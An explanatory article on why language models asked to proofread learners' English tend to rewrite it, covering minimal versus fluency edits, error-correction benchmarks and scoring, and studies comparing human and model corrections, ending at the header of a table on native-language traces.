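# Why language models rewrite text they are asked to proofread, and what happens to its meaning

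## Minimal edits and fluency rewrites

Grammatical error correction is the task of correcting errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation in a text. Tools that did this usefully for people writing in a second language appeared in the 2000s, but for years they fixed small errors, such as a wrong article or verb ending, and missed many others. Large language models usually return clean English when asked to correct an ungrammatical paragraph, but they also tend to replace vocabulary and rebuild sentences that needed only a few small repairs.

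A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, typically an instruction ("fix the grammar") followed by the material to work on. The model usually writes the whole text out again, including the words that needed no correction, whereas a human corrector marks up the writer's own copy.

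*Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the task's name as something of a misnomer because the same systems also have to handle misspellings and badly chosen words. It also isn't always clear what counts as an error. *I sat in the talk* looks like a slip for *I sat in on the talk*, but the writer may mean that they had a seat when most people had to stand. A system that processes one sentence at a time lacks the context to distinguish the two meanings.

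A minimal edit changes only what is wrong. A fluency edit makes wording sound more natural, whether or not grammar requires the change. For example, a learner writes that she wants *explain to you some interesting part from my experience*. Minimal edits add the missing *to* and change *part from* to *parts of*. A fluency edit also changes *explain to you* to *tell you about*, because English speakers usually tell people about experiences rather than explain them. Bryant and colleagues, who give this example, add that nobody has managed to draw a sharp line between the two standards, since a fluent correction has to include the minimal one.

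Overcorrection means changing wording that was already acceptable. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) list synonym swaps, stylistic polish and rephrased clauses as the usual forms of overcorrection by language models. When these changes alter vocabulary and sentence structure well beyond the errors, the result is a generative rewrite. The term follows Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), who call the models' approach to proofreading "generative" in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*. Whether a change is an overcorrection depends on what the writer asked for. Swapping *explain* for *tell* is an overcorrection if she wanted her errors fixed, but it may be useful if she wanted to sound like a native speaker.

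Meaning preservation is the degree to which a corrected text says what its writer meant, including emphasis, certainty and tone. Large edits put it at more risk than small ones, but even adding one word can change the meaning. For example, changing *I sat in the talk* to *I sat in on the talk* may shift the meaning from being seated during the talk to attending it.

### One learner sentence in four versions

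A sentence by a Hindi speaker shows how widely edits can vary. The writer submitted it in an essay to Write & Improve, a website that gives English learners automatic scores and feedback. Nicholls, Caines and Buttery collected more than 23,000 texts from the site in *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*, with minimal corrections made by people. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) ran 450 of the essays through gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to learn how far editing hides a writer's native language. One prompt asked the model to "improve my English grammar and fix my errors", and another asked it to make the text sound natural and fluent while keeping its meaning and tone.

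Each column of the table reads downwards as one complete sentence. Bold marks changes that grammar or spelling required, and italics mark all other changes.

| Learner's original | Human minimal correction | Model correction | Model paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every English learner searches the way how | Every English learner searches **for** the way | Every English learner searches **for** *ways* | Every English learner *seeks ways* |
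| to learn english | to learn **English** | to learn **English**, | to *improve their skills*, |
| while now a days | while **nowadays** | *and* **nowadays**, | *and* **nowadays**, |
| most of learners searches online method. | **most learners search for an** online method. | **most learners** *look* **for** online **methods**. | *most turn to* online **methods**. |

The human corrector made eight changes, all required in correct English: *for* twice, *an*, a capital letter, *nowadays* as one word, *search* to agree with *learners*, and the removal of *how* and *of*. The resulting sentence is correct but still a little odd. A program built for minimal edits produced the same sentence.

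The model's correction makes all the same repairs, though it makes *online method* plural where the human added an article, which is just as good. It also changes *the way* to *ways*, *while* to *and*, and *search* to *look*, and adds a comma after *nowadays*. These extra changes do little harm, although replacing *while* loses the contrast between the two halves of the sentence. They are partly due to the prompt, since "improve" is a looser word than "correct".

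The paraphrase is the smoothest of the four versions and changes the meaning most. The model replaced learning English with improving skills. The learner wrote that most people are searching for an online method, but in the paraphrase they *turn to* such methods, which suggests that they have found some. The model made both changes despite being instructed to preserve meaning.

### Why teachers want small corrections

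Much of the research on error correction developed around language teaching, and teachers have a reason to prefer minimal edits. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (Davis, Caines and colleagues, 2024) takes that reason from guidance Diane Nicholls published in 2003. According to this guidance, edits should be as small as possible, to help the learner say what she was trying to say. Telling her how to say something different may discourage her, and it teaches her to avoid the error rather than correct it.

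The Hindi speaker's first slip was *searches the way*. Correcting it to *searches for the way* shows her that she left out a preposition. The rewrite *seeks ways* replaces her verb with one that doesn't need a preposition, so she could copy it into her essay and still write *searches the answer* the next day.

Minimal edits also suit record-keeping. Coders of the Cambridge Learner Corpus, a collection of exam scripts that Nicholls described in the same 2003 work, marked each error separately. In an example from HLT Magazine, a coder working on *It depends of the weather* types a code for the kind of error, then *of*, then *on*, then the code again. A program can use entries like this to give instant feedback, contribute to a mark, or build a profile of what a learner has and has not mastered. Davis and colleagues list these as the main uses of the technology. A rewritten clause is much less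 useful for these purposes because it no longer pairs each wrong word with its correction.

Teachers sometimes correct even less than the minimal standard requires. Bryant and colleagues describe one large collection of school essays in which teachers left errors uncorrected because too many corrections may discourage a student.

### The case for fluency

*Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) argued that the field had settled for corrections that are grammatical but still read badly. Its example is *From this scope, social media has shorten our distance*. A minimal edit changes *shorten* to *shortened*, which makes the sentence grammatical, but no native speaker would write it. A fluent rewrite also replaces *scope* with *perspective* and *our distance* with *the distance between us*. The paper blamed the practice of coding errors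 by type, which encourages annotators to look for mistakes that fit a label and gives them little reason to change a sentence that is grammatical but unnatural.

They tested the claim on 1,312 sentences from student essays. Three experts, who also wrote the study, and 14 crowdworkers edited sentences under two instructions. One was to make the fewest changes that left the sentence grammatical, and the other was to make whatever changes were needed for it to look like a native speaker wrote it. Other crowdworkers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences on both grammar and fidelity to the original meaning. On the scale derived from those rankings, the experts' fluency edits scored 1.16 and the crowdworkers' 0.98, a statistical tie. The experts' minimal edits scored 0.27, the crowdworkers' −0.02, and the uncorrected sentences −2.93.

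The judges clearly preferred fluent sentences, but minimal correction improved the text's ranking more than the further step to fluency did. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that learners ultimately care about fluency. That may well be true, but rankings of other people's sentences by crowdworkers in the United States do not show it.

Their own data show that giving editors more freedom can change a text's meaning. Under the fluency instruction, the experts made about four changes per sentence and the crowdworkers about seven, against roughly two for minimal edits. One student had written, with some misspelling, that a genetic disorder may or may not be a hereditary disease. An expert kept that claim and improved the English. A crowdworker wrote a polished sentence about genetic factors that people may "simply" carry and the difficulty of detecting a "genetic predisposition", which the student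 had not mentioned.

Fluent corrections also vary much more between editors than minimal ones. Two experts making minimal edits produced the same sentence 39% of the time, and half of those matches were sentences both had left unchanged. Experts making fluency edits matched only 15% of the time. Anyone who wants to score a system against fluent corrections therefore needs several for each sentence.

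*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) contains about 1,500 learner sentences, each with four fluent corrections by different crowdworkers, and has become the standard test of fluent correction. Its annotators were told to make each sentence sound natural to native speakers, but also that "your edits must be conservative" and that they should keep the original words, phrases and structure as far as possible. They could rewrite where a sentence needed it, but were not asked to rewrite wholesale. In a sample of 100 corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit and only 25% a fluency edit.

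Napoles and colleagues also ran four correction systems of the time on the new sentences and examined 100 results from each closely. The system that human judges ranked highest changed the meaning of 15. One learner complained that advertisements made her buy things she had not planned to buy, and her sentence came back in faultless English as *First, please let me buy something bad*.

### Test sets and scores

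Three test sets recur in research on the subject. CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 are named after a conference on language learning by computers and a workshop on educational software that each ran a competition in error correction. The details below come from Bryant and colleagues, and the pairing of test sets with scorers comes from Davis and colleagues.

| Test set | Texts | Sentences | Human corrections of each sentence | Standard | Usual scorer |
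|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | 50 essays by Singapore undergraduates on two topics | 1,312 | 2 at first, up to 18 after later additions | Minimal edits | M2 |
| BEA-2019 | Learner essays at all levels, with some by native speakers | 4,477 | 5 | Minimal edits | ERRANT |
| JFLEG | Single sentences from learners' exam essays | About 1,500 | 4 | Fluency edits | GLEU |

A few of the later corrections of CoNLL-2014 are the fluency edits that Sakaguchi and colleagues collected, but the official ones are minimal.

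Each scorer compares a system's output with human reference corrections. M2 identifies the words and phrases the system changed, groups those changes to fit the annotators' edits as closely as possible, and counts the matches. ERRANT uses fixed rules to extract the edits from any pair of original and corrected sentences, sorts them into 25 types such as determiner or punctuation, and counts matches in the same way. GLEU measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the human corrections, rather than matching individual edits, and penalizes runs that the humans changed but the system did not.

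M2 and ERRANT report their result as F0.5, which combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the system's edits that match the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference edits that the system makes. The formula is

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Suppose a text contains 10 errors. A cautious system fixes 5 of them and changes nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F0.5 score is 0.83. A bolder system fixes 9 of the errors but also makes 12 other changes. Its recall is 0.9, but only 9 of its 21 edits match the reference, so its precision is 0.43. Its F0.5 score is 0.48, well below the cautious system's, even though it fixed almost twice as many errors.

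Rewriting the formula in plain counts shows why. With *h* matching edits, *m* missed errors and *x* changes that match nothing in the reference, it becomes

F0.5 = 1.25h / (1.25h + 0.25m + x)

One unmatched change adds as much to the denominator as four missed errors. The bolder system made 12 extra changes, and it would have scored the same as the cautious one if it had made only 2.

That weighting is sensible for a teaching tool, where a false correction misleads a learner who trusts it. But *x* counts every change that doesn't match the reference, including some good ones. The model's *online methods* in the sentence above would count as an error if the reference said *an online method*. Few collections offer more than one correction of each sentence, and Bryant and colleagues warn that scores often underestimate systems for that reason. A low F0.5 is good evidence that a system departed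 from the annotators' corrections, but weaker evidence that it made the text worse. The score also doesn't distinguish a system that changes nothing from one whose every change is wrong, since both get zero.

The choice of standard can decide which system looks best. Napoles and colleagues compared four systems. On CoNLL-2014, a system tuned to M2 came first with 49.5 out of 100, and another came third with 39.9. On JFLEG, the third-place system came first in the human ranking and by GLEU, and it beat the CoNLL-2014 leader on every measure. Language models have since shown the same pattern on a larger scale, doing well on JFLEG and poorly on the minimal-edit sets when simply asked to correct text.

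### How much human proofreaders change

Human proofreaders do not agree on whether their job is limited to correcting errors. Sung and colleagues contrast a traditional definition, which covers surface errors and leaves content alone, with a much wider one that includes any written change a third party makes to a student's unfinished work.

Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, gave one weak essay by a Chinese master's student to fourteen people who proofread for students at British universities. He told them to proofread it as they normally would. The essay was 2,511 words long, and they could skip 676 of those words. They each made between 113 and 472 interventions, and the heaviest proofreader averaged about one for every four words that needed reading.

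They differed even more in how much of the text they altered. Of the 113 interventions at the low end, only 29 changed the text. The other 84 were queries and comments, many of them just a code such as "WW" for "wrong word", which left the student to find the right one. All 472 interventions at the high end changed the text.

The essay was full of errors, so most of those 472 may have been justified, but by the proofreader's own account some were not. She overcorrected, for example, when she changed *composition structure* to *the structure of the composition*. She later told Harwood that this was "not a necessary change" but was "more like I would say it". At the other extreme, a colleague refused on principle to make the essay grammatically perfect. She thought it was enough if the message got across, and that doing more would mean doing the student's work.

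Human proofreaders also lose meaning. The student's sentence contrasted selective feedback, which deals with a learner's worst and most frequent errors, with comprehensive feedback. One proofreader dropped the mention of comprehensive feedback, and another conflated the two kinds. Only one of the fourteen proofreaders had formal training in proofreading, and it was for work with publishers.

Narrower instructions and more experienced proofreaders seem to reduce the variation between proofreaders without removing it. Sung and colleagues report a trial in which five professional proofreaders corrected the same eight learner essays. Their instructions were to edit errors and inappropriate wording until the essays were fully intelligible, and not to rewrite. The lightest editor changed 40 words on average and the heaviest about 60, a ratio of about 1.5 to one, compared with four to one in Harwood's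 study. The two ratios are only roughly comparable because Harwood counted interventions and this trial counted words. The gap is still large enough that comparing a language model with a single human proofreader would give very different results depending on the proofreader.

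## Benchmark tests of overcorrection, 2023 to 2026

### ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several research groups ran it on the test sets they had been using for older correction systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, typed 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014 into the chat window, after a one-line request to correct grammatical errors. They gave the same sentences to Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, and to GECToR, a research program that tags words with the edits they need.

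ChatGPT caught the most errors, with a recall of 62.8%, against 51.1% for Grammarly and 38.4% for GECToR. But its precision was the lowest of the three at 51.2%, so about half of its edits did not match the annotators' corrections. Its F0.5 score was 53.1, against 63.3 for Grammarly. Two annotators then checked 20 of the sentences by hand. ChatGPT missed 3 errors and made 30 changes that went beyond the reference corrections. Grammarly missed 14 errors and made 1 such change, and GECToR missed 13 and made none.

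One of the 100 sentences included the words *if exercising is helpful for family potential disease*. ChatGPT changed this to *if exercise is helpful in preventing potential family diseases*, and further on it changed *chances* to *opportunities*, although there was nothing wrong with *chances*. The change to *in preventing* is harder to judge, because the writer very likely meant prevention, and *helpful for* a disease sounds as if exercise benefits the disease. The human reference kept *helpful for*, so both changes are overcorrections by Wu and colleagues' definition.

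Wu and colleagues ran Grammarly over ChatGPT's output and found little left to correct. The F0.5 score rose by only half a point, so bad English did not cause the low score. Running Grammarly over GECToR's output, by contrast, raised its recall by 16.5 points.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, used full test sets and found a much wider gap. They compared ChatGPT with T5, a Google language model that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of this one task. On BEA-2019, T5 had a precision of 73.4, a recall of 67.0 and an F0.5 score of 72.0. ChatGPT, with one worked example in its prompt, had a slightly higher recall of 69.7, but its precision was 34.6 and its F0.5 score 38.4.

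As counts, those percentages mean that for every 100 errors the annotators corrected, T5 made about 91 edits, 67 of which matched the annotators' corrections. ChatGPT made about 200 edits, 70 of which matched. The two systems fixed nearly the same number of errors, but ChatGPT made about 130 edits that matched nothing in the reference, compared with about 24 for T5, even though its prompt asked it to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible.

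With three examples in the prompt, ChatGPT nearly matched the best system on JFLEG, where the human corrections are fluency edits. It scored 63.5 on GLEU, slightly above the fine-tuned T5 and 1.2 points below the best system. With one example, it scored 59.7. Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, found the same split between benchmarks for GPT-4. It scored 65.0 on JFLEG, the highest result they knew of and above the 62.4 that a human corrector gets when scored against the other three. With the same prompt, it scored 52.8 on BEA-2019, where a specialized system had reached 72.9.

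Not every language model overcorrects, though. Davis and colleagues tested ten, mostly with prompts that asked for the smallest possible changes. None came near the specialized systems on minimal edits. The best scored 57.2 on CoNLL-2014, against 69.6 for the best specialized system, while on JFLEG the gap was only about two points. On a set of exam essays by intermediate learners, the smaller models mostly corrected too little. Google's Flan-T5 had a precision of 61.5 and a recall of only 21.3, so it left nearly four in five errors uncorrected. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 39.8 and a recall of 50.4. Flan-T5 scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the test portion of those essays, largely because it made fewer changes.

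### Models from 2026

Karpo and Chernodub repeated the test on seven newer models, including a top-tier model from each of the three big American companies. They used a plain prompt, adapted from Coyne and colleagues, to have each model return the sentence with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed, or copy it if there were none. They gave no examples and didn't tell the model to limit its changes. The table compares the results with some from 2023 and with those of the best fine-tuned single model on this test set.

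| Model | Study | What the prompt asked for | F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fang and colleagues | Corrections that keep the sentence structure | 50.3 |
| ChatGPT | Fang and colleagues | The same, step by step, with one example | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Davis and colleagues | The smallest possible change, with one example | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 48.2 |
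| Gemini 3.1-Pro | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Karpo and Chernodub | All errors fixed | 60.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Quoted by Karpo and Chernodub | No plain prompt | 70.3 |

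GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models scored below the ChatGPT of 2023, but that doesn't mean they are worse at grammar. All seven models had high recall and poor precision under this prompt, the same pattern as in 2023. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer models because the older results came from prompts that asked for some restraint, unlike this one. Still, it shows that after three years of progress, most of the newer models did not treat "fix the errors" as a request to fix only the errors.

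Stronger models aren't reliably more restrained. Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on one good graphics card, scored five points higher than GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the rest, and nobody outside Anthropic is well placed to explain why. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration once, so gaps of a point or two mean little. They also warn that the commercial models may have been trained on the CoNLL-2014 essays, but that would tend to raise their scores.

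Progress looks somewhat better on BEA-2019. Working back from the gains that Karpo and Chernodub report, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored about 56.5 with the plain prompt. For every 100 errors that the annotators corrected, it made about 74 edits that matched theirs and 65 that did not, half as many unmatched edits as Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT made. The improvement nearly disappears when compared with other results from 2023. GPT-4 had already scored 52.8 with a similar prompt and two examples, and Loem and colleagues, whom Karpo and Chernodub quote, scored 57.4 with a GPT-3.5 model by giving it sixteen examples.

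Prompts matter at least as much as the model's age. In another 2026 test that Karpo and Chernodub quote, Türker and Eryiğit told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make minimal edits, and it scored 67.1 on CoNLL-2014, about 13 points higher than its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored with the plain prompt. Fine-tuning has an effect of similar size. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the BEA-2019 development essays, which are separate from the test essays. It scored 45.9 with a prompt alone and 66.0 after fine-tuning. The models seem able to make small corrections, but an ordinary request doesn't get them to do so.

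### Languages other than English

Fang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on German and Chinese. In both languages it caught more errors than the fine-tuned systems but also made more unmatched changes. The gap in F0.5 score was fairly small in German, where ChatGPT's best was 63.5, against 70.2 for a mid-sized fine-tuned multilingual T5 and 76.0 for the best system. In Chinese it scored 28.7 against 37.0, on a test set where every system did badly.

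The main source for a wider range of languages is a 2025 competition that covered twelve European languages, from Czech to Ukrainian. *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks, one for minimal edits, ranked by F0.5, and one for fluency edits, ranked by the Scribendi score. The Scribendi score is calculated without a human reference. It rises when a language model calculates that the corrected text is more predictable than the original, and falls when the text becomes less predictable or changes too much.

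The organizers supplied a baseline: Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, with a prompt and a single example. In the minimal track, only the winner, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, beat it consistently, while the runner-up beat it on F0.5 in seven of the twelve languages. In the fluency track, the winner's lead was narrower, and in a few cases the baseline came out ahead. That fits the English results, but it is weak evidence because the two tracks used different metrics and only four teams took part. The rules also barred entrants from putting the essays into commercial models, so the competition did not test how ChatGPT or Claude handles languages such as Latvian.

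The organizers also read a handful of the corrected texts, in five languages, and found that fine-tuning had sometimes made systems correct too little. The winning system for minimal edits had a slight tendency to leave errors in, and the runner-up missed more than 80% of the errors that the human corrector had fixed in a Russian essay. In Italian, though, the runner-up made unrequested fluency edits.

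Ukrainian is the one language here with results for recent commercial models. *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested eleven of them with several kinds of prompt. Gemini 3.1-Pro scored highest, at 69.2, while the best fine-tuned system had scored 73.1. With plain instructions and no examples, only the Claude models did better when instructed in Ukrainian rather than English.

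### Good corrections that count as errors

All these scores count a good correction as an error if the annotators chose a different one, as with *online methods* earlier. A model that edits more has more chances to lose points this way, so the scores are biased against such models.

*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) showed that collecting more reference corrections cannot fix the problem with scoring systems against them, because a few valid corrections of a sentence are common and a great many are rare. It also showed that this scoring gives systems an incentive to leave an error alone even when they could correct it properly. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the usual scores agree less well with human judges on modern systems than on older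 ones, and do relatively badly on fluent corrections with many edits, which are the kind that language models produce.

The types of edit that most often fail to match the reference are consistent with the objection. Labib and colleagues broke down the edits of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. About 11% of its spelling corrections matched nothing in the reference, compared with 53% of its noun replacements. A misspelled word usually has one right spelling, whereas a poorly chosen noun may have several good replacements, so some of that 53% must be good corrections that the annotator didn't happen to choose. But the 53% would also include any replacements of nouns that were fine to begin with, and the figure doesn't show how many of each there were.

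To estimate how many unmatched edits are good, Labib and colleagues also took 1,730 corrections in which their fine-tuned GPT-4o had departed from the reference, and asked two other language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which version was better. Two people decided the cases where the models disagreed, about a third of the total. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases, preferred the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equally good in 38.2%, so they found roughly three quarters of the supposed mistakes at least as good as the reference.

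That is a big correction to the scores, but it may not apply to a model given a plain prompt. The model in this test had been fine-tuned on minimal edits and made far fewer unmatched changes. Even on the generous assumption that the same share of ChatGPT's unmatched changes in 2023 were acceptable, about 35 of the 130 it made per 100 errors would be worse than what the annotators wrote. T5 made only 24 unmatched changes per 100 errors, counting both good and bad ones.

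The judges were also asked to choose the better correction, but a good correction can still be unnecessary. If a model changes *chances* to *opportunities*, a judge will probably call the two versions equally valid, even though the student has lost a word she used correctly.

The same problem affects a more ambitious defense of the models, *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2026), which scored systems against "closest-gold" references. To make one, a person or a language model corrects the errors that remain in the system's output, rather than correcting the learner's sentence from scratch. Scores based on references that Claude and Llama made this way agreed well with scores based on human ones, while the standard scores agreed weakly or not at all. By this measure, GPT-4 beat specialized systems in almost all of the twelve languages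 tested, although it had appeared to lag behind them before.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was better at producing correct text than its scores suggested, but not that it left good wording alone. Someone who builds a reference by repairing the model's output has no reason to undo a harmless synonym swap, so the swap stays in the reference and counts as a match instead of an overcorrection.

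Scores that use no reference corrections, if anything, penalize rewriting less. In *LLM-based post-editing as reference-free GEC evaluation*, Östling, Kurfalı and Caines (2025) had a language model correct each system's output again, and they scored systems higher when the model made fewer changes. This ranked English systems almost exactly as human judges did. But a very small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, did nearly as well without seeing the learner's original sentence. A score computed without the original can't detect overcorrection. Katinskaia and Yangarber (2024) raised this concern in *GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction*. They agree that references underrate GPT-3.5, but they kept using them because they had no other way to check that the model was correcting the sentence rather than replacing it with a coherent but irrelevant one.

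The Scribendi score has a similar bias. In Labib and colleagues' results, the unmodified GPT-4o had the highest Scribendi score of all the systems but one of the lowest F0.5 scores. Scribendi seems to reward smooth, predictable wording. Labib and colleagues think it penalizes heavy editing, but that seems backwards, since the unmodified model presumably edited more heavily. Karpo and Chernodub found that the score fell almost steadily as they got the same models to edit less.

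Changing how a model is used while keeping the references fixed is a better way to find out what the references don't explain. Karpo and Chernodub did this, though for another reason, when they gave Gemini 3.1-Pro stricter instructions and some examples, and fed it fifteen sentences at a time. On BEA-2019, its matching edits fell from about 74 to 68 per 100 errors, and its unmatched edits fell from 65 to 24. The references had the same gaps in both runs, so the gaps can't account for the difference. A few of the 40 or so changes that disappeared may have been good repairs in an unusual form. Most were probably optional, since the model dropped them all and lost only about six of the corrections that the annotators wanted. The remaining 24 are about as many as the fine-tuned T5 made in 2023.

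## Human and model corrections of the same essays compared

Benchmark scores count how many of a model's changes differ from a human correction, but they show little about how those changes affect the writing. Several studies have instead compared whole texts before and after a model edited them, measuring vocabulary, sentence structure, and how well a program can tell who wrote them.

### Vocabulary and sentence structure

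Sung and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and models, using 656 essays by 328 college students from ten Asian countries and regions. Each student had written one essay on whether college students should have part-time jobs and one on whether restaurants should ban smoking. Five professional proofreaders had already corrected the essays for a public collection. Sung and colleagues then had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8b, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 correct the originals. DeepSeek had made the small version by training Llama 3.1-8b on the output of a much larger model.

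They calculated 192 measures of vocabulary and grammar for every version and kept 15, partly by discarding those that showed no visible difference between versions. The table gives the average change from the learner's original on seven of those 15, and the change in length.

| Change from the learner's original | Human proofreaders | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8b | DeepSeek-R1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
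| Length of the essay, in words | −1.0 | +6.1 | −3.4 | −15.1 |
| Different words in the essay | +0.6 | +20.0 | +16.7 | +16.8 |
| Association between neighboring words | +0.35 | +0.65 | +0.62 | +0.60 |
| Frequency of its content words in general English (log scale) | −0.02 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Concreteness of its words | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Adjectives attached to nouns, per 10,000 words | +18 | +138 | +127 | +205 |
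| Nominalizations, per 10,000 words | +58 | +152 | +103 | +214 |
| *Be* as a main verb, per 10,000 words | +10 | −57 | −42 | −84 |

Human and model corrections differ most in how they affect the number of different words in an essay. The proofreaders left this number almost unchanged, even though in the trial described earlier they changed between 40 and 60 words of an essay on average. Their replacements must therefore have been about as varied as the words they removed. GPT-4o raised the number by 20 while lengthening the essay by only six words, which means that it replaced about 14 repeated words with new ones. The same calculation gives about 32 for the DeepSeek model. Sung and colleagues also noticed in the texts themselves that the models often swapped a repeated word for an alternative when there was no need to.

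Neighboring words are strongly associated if they occur together more often than chance would predict, as *heavy* and *rain* do but *big* and *rain* don't. Both the proofreaders and the models raised the essays' association score, making the learners' word combinations more natural. The models raised it nearly twice as much. The proofreaders made a statistically significant difference on only one other measure in the table, nominalization, which is the use of nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as *responsibility* from *responsible*.

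Only the models made the vocabulary rarer and more abstract. The frequency measure is based on how common each content word is in a large collection of English web pages, and the concreteness measure on people's ratings of how tangible a word's meaning is, so *chair* scores high and *justice* low. The models also moved the essays toward words that fewer other words bring to mind, as measured in experiments where people hear a word and respond with the first one they think of.

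The models added between one and two adjectives per 100 words, compared with about 0.2 for the proofreaders. The models also used more clauses whose verb is an infinitive or an *-ing* form, and fewer sentences that depend on *is* or *are*.

Two examples show what these averages mean for a learner. One learner wrote *I often can smell*, which needs at most a change of word order, but a model changed it to *I often catch a whiff*. A whiff is faint and brief, so the change weakens the complaint if the sentence comes from an essay on smoking in restaurants, as seems likely. Another learner wrote that something would *become the social problem*. A model corrected the article but also added a judgment about how serious the problem is, making it *become a significant social problem*.

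A third learner wrote *Because the company that need worker will ask the job experiences*, and got back *Companies looking to hire often require prior work experience*. The new version is much better English, but it replaces *ask* with the stronger *require* and *will* with the weaker *often*, and it drops *because*, which tied the sentence to the learner's argument. *Because companies that need workers will ask for job experience* would have fixed the errors without these changes.

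The comparison has a serious problem, though. As mentioned earlier, the proofreaders were told not to rewrite, which meant adding no new content and leaving the essay's organization alone. Sung and colleagues gave the models the rest of the proofreaders' instructions almost word for word but left out this ban, which would have discouraged rewriting. They still describe the prompt as aligned with the human instructions.

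So the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from their instructions. A ban on new content might have kept out *significant*, but it is less clear that it would have stopped *catch a whiff*, which leaves the content and organization roughly unchanged. The proofreaders also marked up the learner's own copy in Microsoft Word, while the models wrote each essay out again. The results describe well what people get when they ask a model to fix errors and awkward wording, but they don't fairly test whether a model can proofread like a professional.

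The three models behaved very similarly. Sung and colleagues combined the main measures into one score for vocabulary and one for sentence structure, then checked whether essays that scored high in one model's version also scored high in the others'. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when the rankings agree perfectly, was 0.83 for vocabulary and 0.81 for sentence structure.

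These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they describe the finished essays, not the changes, and some students had larger vocabularies to begin with. Three models that left every essay untouched would have scored a perfect 1. The table provides better evidence, since all three models changed every measure except length in the same direction and by similar amounts. Two of the models share a parent model, but that doesn't explain the similarity, because GPT-4o matched Llama on vocabulary more closely than DeepSeek did.

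Newer models also change vocabulary more than people do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), gpt-5-mini was given general requests to revise an essay and shifted the mix of words nearly three times as far as human revisers did.

However, the growth in vocabulary may be limited to learners' essays. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open models edit 1,000 English texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and research abstracts. They used 31 prompts, ranging from fixing grammar to adding detail, and analyzed 273,420 of the edited versions. Vocabulary became more varied on average, but the increase was only about a quarter of the typical variation in that change from text to text, so variety must have fallen in many texts. In the learners' essays, the equivalent increase was between two and three and a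 half times the typical variation. The two measures aren't identical, but that can't explain such a large difference. Writers of encyclopedia articles and research abstracts probably have fewer gaps in their vocabulary for a model to fill, and some of the prompts asked for shorter or plainer text.

Shan and colleagues found that editing almost always lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and adjectives, relative to function words, such as *the* and *of*. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, in which the models added nouns or adjectives. The mix of prompts may explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

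### Traces of a writer's native language

People who write in a second language tend to carry over habits from their first. Native language identification means working out a writer's first language from those habits. Most research on it has used essays by language students, whose grammatical errors give strong clues. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) explains that the clues in fluent writing are subtler preferences of style. Programs trained on learners' errors do badly on such writing. Applying native language identification to corrected essays is therefore a useful way to find out whether the correction removed only the errors or other habits as well.

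Uluslu and colleagues tested 450 essays, 50 each by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. The essays averaged 193 words. The researchers hid names, places, nationalities and foreign words, then had GPT-4o choose the writer's language from a list that also included "other". They asked three times, with the options in a different order each time, and combined the answers. They repeated the test with Qwen3.6-Plus. Guessing among the nine languages would be right about 11% of the time.

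| Version of the essay | Difference from the human correction, in words per 100 | Identified by GPT-4o | Identified by Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
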